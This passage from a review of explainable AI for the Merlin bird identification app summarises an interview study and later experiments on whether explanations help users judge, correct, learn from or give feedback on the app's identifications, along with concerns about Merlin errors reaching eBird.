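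Such errors may soon spread more easily. *Merlin bird ID app is now eyeing a global database* (Pal, 2026) reported in July that Merlin's identifications would soon go into eBird. *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a huge biodiversity database* (Coleman, 2026) specifies that the app will log recordings of birdsong. Merlin's rarity symbols already depend on eBird sightings, so mistakes that get past eBird's reviewers could affect what other users see. A persuasive explanation could make users less likely to catch those mistakes before they reach eBird.

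### A design for Merlin

Kim and colleagues propose combining prototypes and concepts. Merlin would show the user's photo with boxes around the parts that match prototypes. Tapping a box would show the matching prototype and a short label, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Users and bird experts would help choose a small set of prototypes for each species, leaving out dull or redundant ones. Anyone who wanted the scores and weights could open them separately.

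The design deals with most of the complaints. Tapping reduces clutter, labels clarify ambiguous boxes, and people who dislike numbers don't have to see them. *This looks like what?* also suggests combining prototypes with named concepts. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a later study with mock-ups, found that participants preferred explanations that reveal details on hover to static ones.

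Choosing the prototypes could conflict with faithfulness, however. If the model relies on a bird's feet, or on the branch it is sitting on, removing that box makes the explanation tidier but hides what the model did, including the kind of error P13 wanted to report to developers. Curation avoids this problem only if developers restrict the model itself to the approved prototypes.

The design also covers only photos, so it wouldn't highlight the relevant part of a recording, as P10 had asked.

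### Four recommendations

The first recommendation is to design explanations with end users, which reflects the main argument for human-centred XAI. People need explanations for practical tasks, such as rejecting a wrong answer or learning a field mark. A method can be technically sound and faithful to the model but useless for these tasks, and its developers may have no way to notice.

In hour-long interviews, birders pointed out that example photos largely repeated what Merlin already shows, that boxes around feet are rarely useful, and that CUB's features aren't the ones birders talk about. Researchers would not have found any of these problems by improving accuracy on CUB. Users and researchers can both be wrong about what will help users, and researchers know less about the task. Ideas from both need testing, but researchers will have better ideas to test if they ask users first.

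*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows one way to involve users after a model is built. Participants looked for CUB prototypes that mixed two features and sorted the image patches into two groups. They then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

Kim and colleagues' second recommendation is that explanations should answer "why" as well as "what". They acknowledge that finding causes inside vision models is an open problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating versions of a photo with and without a feature to see whether the model's answer changes. This would show whether the eyebrow affected the answer. But P17, who asked "why was it important?" about a highlighted region, might also have wanted to know why the eyebrow matters to a birder, a question one can answer from a field guide without access to the model.

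Third, explanations should combine several forms and kinds of evidence where this helps. Seven participants suggested pairing prototypes with another form of explanation. Others asked why Merlin treats photos and sounds separately, when birders use sight, song and location together. Combining forms is mostly a matter of design, but combining evidence would mean changing Merlin itself, because a faithful explanation can cite a bird's song only if the AI used the song. Adding material also takes more of the user's attention, which the study of concept lists showed to be limited.

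Finally, Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations rigorously throughout development to check whether a method does what its developers intended and whether it helps with the intended use. They argue that this should happen before explanations cause harm, since earlier research had found that explanations can mislead people or make them trust an AI too much.

Developers often use automatic measures instead. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which presents a new prototype method, acknowledges that human judgement would be ideal but uses two computed measures of visual similarity because they are more feasible. HIVE gives some reason for caution. It tested three different automatic measures, which score how well a heatmap lines up with the object in the photo, and found almost no correlation with people's confidence in the model's answers.

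Kim also disputes that human studies are too expensive. One HIVE study of Grad-CAM with 50 participants cost $70, though designing such a study takes time and expertise. Asking participants for their opinion is not enough. In her later work on language models, people rated answers with explanations more highly but also overrelied on them more.

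## What later experiments found about these uses

Several research teams have tested whether explanations help people do what Merlin's users hoped to do with them. Most of the tests involved identifying birds from photos, and none used Merlin itself. The most relevant evidence on using explanations to give developers feedback is a news report about the app, not an experiment.

### Deciding when to trust an answer

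In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond when an AI gives a right answer with a wrong explanation, or a wrong answer with an explanation that fits it perfectly.

Their 136 participants each worked through twelve photos from CUB. For each photo, they named the species, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The AI identified six of the twelve birds correctly. As the explanation, one group read a sentence listing features, such as a yellow belly and a grey head. The other group saw the three training photos that the model treated as most similar. The researchers used a short identification test to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

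Half of the explanations were wrong. The team picked these from what the system had actually produced. A sentence counted as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named, for instance if it described a Cerulean Warbler as having a grey head. A set of photos counted as wrong if at least two of the three showed some other species. By this definition, an explanation can be "correct" even when the AI names the wrong bird, for example, when all three photos show the species it named.

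Experts who had first named a bird correctly often gave up their answer when the AI contradicted them. They kept it only 29% of the time when all three photos supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 57% when the photos showed other species. Sometimes the photos revealed the right answer. For example, the AI called one Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three similar photos were of Tennessee Warblers.

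When the AI was right, mismatched photos made non-experts who had started with a wrong answer 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer. People seem to have treated agreement among the photos as a sign that the AI was right, but in this experiment it often wasn't.

Errors in the text made less difference. When the AI was wrong, a factual mistake in the text didn't make experts more likely to keep their own right answer. That is a problem for P18's plan to doubt an identification when the AI gets the beak wrong, which works only if users notice the error and act on it.

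With the AI's help, experts' accuracy rose from 46–48% to 55–57%, higher than the AI's own 50%. Non-experts' accuracy rose from 6–8% to 43–46%, so they would have done slightly better by copying all of the AI's answers. These gains can't be attributed to the explanations, because no group saw the AI's answers without them.

Morrison and colleagues also varied the wording, from "definitely" to "might be", and found no effect on how much people relied on the AI. This is weak evidence about whether the tentative wording P7 wanted would help, because the wording in the experiment did not reflect the AI's confidence. Many participants (31) said the tone should depend on how confident the AI is.

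Text explanations can be persuasive in other settings. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

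### Letting users correct the AI's features

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested P18's idea more directly. It used a model that first predicts which features are present and then calculates the species from those features alone. A user who spots a mistake in the predicted features can correct it and see whether the species prediction changes.

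The bird experiment had 342 participants, who had to tell Le Conte's Sparrows from Savannah Sparrows. The model used six features, including a striped chest, a white throat and a warm-coloured eyebrow. Each person judged ten photos, of which the model had classified eight correctly, and nobody learned whether their answers were right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four kinds of support:

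| Support | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| The model's answer | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and feature list | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable feature list | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures are calculations from the other columns and could be off by four or five points.

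Both groups with feature lists did significantly better than people working alone, while the group that saw only the model's answer did not. But neither list group did significantly better than the answer-only group, so we can't conclude that the lists themselves helped. Most of the improvement came from photos the model got right. On the photos it got wrong, people with AI support seem to have done worse than people without it, though with only two such photos per person the differences weren't significant.

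Editing the list looks more promising. Participants changed 33% of the features the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right, so they were mostly using the tool as intended. Thirty of the 86 participants in the group never changed anything. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, which is just significantly higher than the answer-only group's (p = 0.049), and raises its accuracy on the model's mistakes from 60% to 65%.

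That comparison is weaker than the others because people chose whether to edit, and those who did may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the result, because leaving out the non-editors made no such difference in their other experiment.

In that experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The features, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were vaguer. AI support raised accuracy from 76% to 81–83%, but the feature lists did not significantly improve it further overall. People were also no more accurate on emails where they had edited a feature.

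From the contrast between the two experiments, the researchers conclude that feature lists help under three conditions:

- **The task feels difficult.** People who are already confident in their own answer have little reason to study an explanation.
- **The features are easy to identify.** Anyone can see whether a sparrow's chest is striped, but two people may disagree about whether an email has an operational tone, so they can't tell whether the model got it wrong.
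- **Users work with the list.** Correcting a feature shows whether the answer depends on it, which reading the list does not.

These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. The birds were both less familiar than the emails and easier to describe, so the experiments can't separate the first condition from the second. One email result is also evidence against them, because vague features apparently helped people catch the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw the feature list were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047).

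The sparrow task was also much easier than Merlin's. It involved two species, and the researchers had checked by hand that all six features were visible in every photo. An app that covers thousands of species would need far more features, and its users would often upload photos that hide some of them, such as a photo of a bird's back.

### Learning to identify birds

Fourteen Merlin users hoped explanations would teach them to identify birds unaided, and early experiments provided some support for this hope. In Yash Goyal and colleagues' *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), 26 graduate students in machine learning learned to tell pairs of bird species apart. For each pair, they practised on nine photos and then classified five more from memory.

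A student who got a practice photo wrong received one of three kinds of feedback: only a message that the answer was wrong, that message with a Grad-CAM heatmap, or a highlighted region in the photo and another in a photo of the other species. Swapping the two highlighted regions would push the model towards the other answer, so they show what distinguishes the two birds.

Students scored 71% after the plain feedback, 74% after heatmaps and 79% after the paired regions. The advantage of the paired regions was significant only at the 87% confidence level over plain feedback and the 51% level over heatmaps, while researchers usually require 95%. In a smaller test with nine people who knew no machine learning, the paired regions raised scores from 62% to 72%.

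Kim and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which Pazzani and colleagues found that explanations helped undergraduates learn to distinguish birds. They note that both experiments used fairly easy tasks, with only two species to choose from.

A much larger experiment found no learning from an AI's explanations. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked 1,200 crowdworkers to identify three commonly confused species of wild bee. Participants classified ten photos alone, ten with the AI's help and ten more alone, so that any learning would show up as better performance in the last round than in the first.

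In all six groups, accuracy rose while the AI was helping and then fell back to about where it had started. Two groups saw no explanations, two saw concept explanations and two saw example explanations. Even while the AI was helping, people who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only its answer.

This result is discouraging, but the experiment doesn't closely match what Merlin's users had in mind. The crowdworkers earned a few cents per batch and had no particular reason to learn about bees. They could look at a labelled photo of each species throughout, so they may have learned what was easy to learn before the AI appeared. They may also have been tired by the last ten photos. Most importantly, their only guide in the middle round was an AI that was sometimes wrong, whereas Goyal's students found out when they had made a mistake. A birder who checks Merlin's answers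 in the field is somewhere between these two groups.

In the bee experiment, people shown example explanations were also more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong. They gave the same wrong answer 63% and 69% of the time, compared with 47% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 45% and 48% for those shown concept explanations. The example photos always came from bees that the model had classified the same way, so they could only support its answer. In the bird experiment, similar photos could show a different species and so warn the user. Users would lose that warning if a developer chose only examples that matched the answer.

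In a later experiment, one group saw the AI's confidence next to its answer, a feature eight Merlin users had asked for. This group copied the AI's wrong answers 52% of the time, slightly more often than people who saw no confidence figure.

People may also learn the wrong thing from explanations, as P19 and P20 feared. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Those who had seen incorrect explanations did worse afterwards without its help.

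In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people learned to predict a simulated AI's decisions about graphs from highlighted sections. Their predictions got worse when the highlighting was only 70% correct. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Similarly, a birder could get good at predicting Merlin's identifications without learning how to tell two wren species apart.

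### Helping the AI

Four Merlin users wanted to help the app get more answers right. Sunnie Kim later worked on a tool that lets people do something similar, and Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues tested it in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look...* (2024).

The tool works with a bird classifier that divides a photo into a grid of 49 squares and compares them with matching squares in similar training photos:

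1. The user sees the classifier's answer and the squares it relied on.
2. The user selects the squares it should rely on instead, such as those covering the beak.
3. The classifier gives a new answer with a new explanation.
4. The user can try other squares, and finally accepts or rejects the original answer.

In one example, the classifier misidentified a Cardinal as a Summer Tanager when it compared only the body, but identified the bird correctly after the user added the beak to the comparison.

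Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions, some with this tool and some with a fixed explanation. Their accuracy was 73.6% with the tool and 72.7% with the fixed explanation, which isn't a significant difference. When the classifier's original answer was wrong, they did no better with the tool (59%) than with the fixed explanation (60%).

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The birds in CUB photos are usually large and well centred, so the classifier was already using the right part of the image. And when it couldn't recognise the bird, pointing it to better squares often didn't help. The tool could even mislead people, probably because they took an unchanged answer as confirmation. If the classifier kept a wrong answer after the user redirected it, people spotted the mistake only 53% of the time, compared with 65% when it switched to the right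 one.

This experiment measured whether people judged the first answer correctly, not whether their guidance made the classifier more accurate, so it did not quite test what Merlin's users wanted. Choosing squares is also different from taking a better photo. If a branch hides the Marsh Wren's eyebrow, no choice of squares will reveal it, but a second photo from another angle might. No participants in these experiments were asked to take another photo.

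Panigrahi and colleagues came closer to addressing P20's question about what to change in a photo. Their 2025 study let 24 people change the appearance of six parts of a bird, for instance by turning a red wing blue, and see how the AI's answer and explanation changed.

Half of them found this overwhelming. Six parts with two options each make 64 possible birds, and participants had about two minutes with each explanation. One edit could change several parts of the explanation, and its effect could depend on earlier edits, so 11 people struggled to work out which edits had caused which changes. Most coped by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying the next. The researchers recommend limiting the tool to one edit at a time and offering fewer options.

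Yet 20 of the 24 found the editing useful for understanding how the AI reasons in general. Six used it to clear up a misunderstanding about the concept explanation, such as what the crossed-out features meant. Editing was the only tool in the study that let people test a guess about the AI.

Even a simpler version wouldn't answer P20's question, because a photographer can't change the colour of a wing. A useful tool would show how Merlin's answer depends on things like the angle and the light. According to Audubon, Merlin does give users a simpler prompt, a reminder to turn on location services, which narrows the possible answers to birds found in the area.

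### Feedback and mistakes in eBird

Three users wanted to send corrections to Merlin's developers, but one of them, P19, also feared that mistakes would go back to the AI as data. The reports reaching eBird show how part of this could happen.

Tim Carney, a volunteer who reviews eBird sightings in several Maryland counties, told Audubon that he used to get up to 50 reports per migration season of uncommon species that needed more evidence. His workload has since grown dramatically, which he attributes to people relying on Sound ID. Merlin has mistakenly identified a Little Ringed Plover, a species native to Europe, in Arkansas and a South American jay in a Michigan backyard.

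Those errors are easy to catch, but the Philadelphia Vireo is a harder case because it is uncommon and sounds very like the common Red-eyed Vireo. The songs differ partly in their rhythm over time, but Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces. Reviewers now see many more reports of Philadelphia Vireos.

For a feedback loop, a wrong identification would have to reach eBird, get past the reviewers and then influence Merlin. Wrong identifications clearly do reach eBird, and they could influence Merlin because recordings that users upload with their sightings help to train it. It is uncertain whether they get past the reviewers. Audubon reports that it isn't yet clear whether Merlin has affected the quality of eBird's data.

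More reports don't necessarily mean more errors. Merlin's project manager, Drew Weber, thinks birders used to overlook Philadelphia Vireos and that the app is helping to correct this. The app also detects high-pitched songs that people with hearing loss miss. Reviewers can check an uploaded recording, which they can't do with a written report alone.

These mistakes involved sound, and users saw none of the explanations mocked up in the Merlin study, which were for photos. Whether explanations would lead users to pass on more or fewer mistakes probably depends on the form of the explanation, which affected how often people copied wrong answers in the bee experiment.
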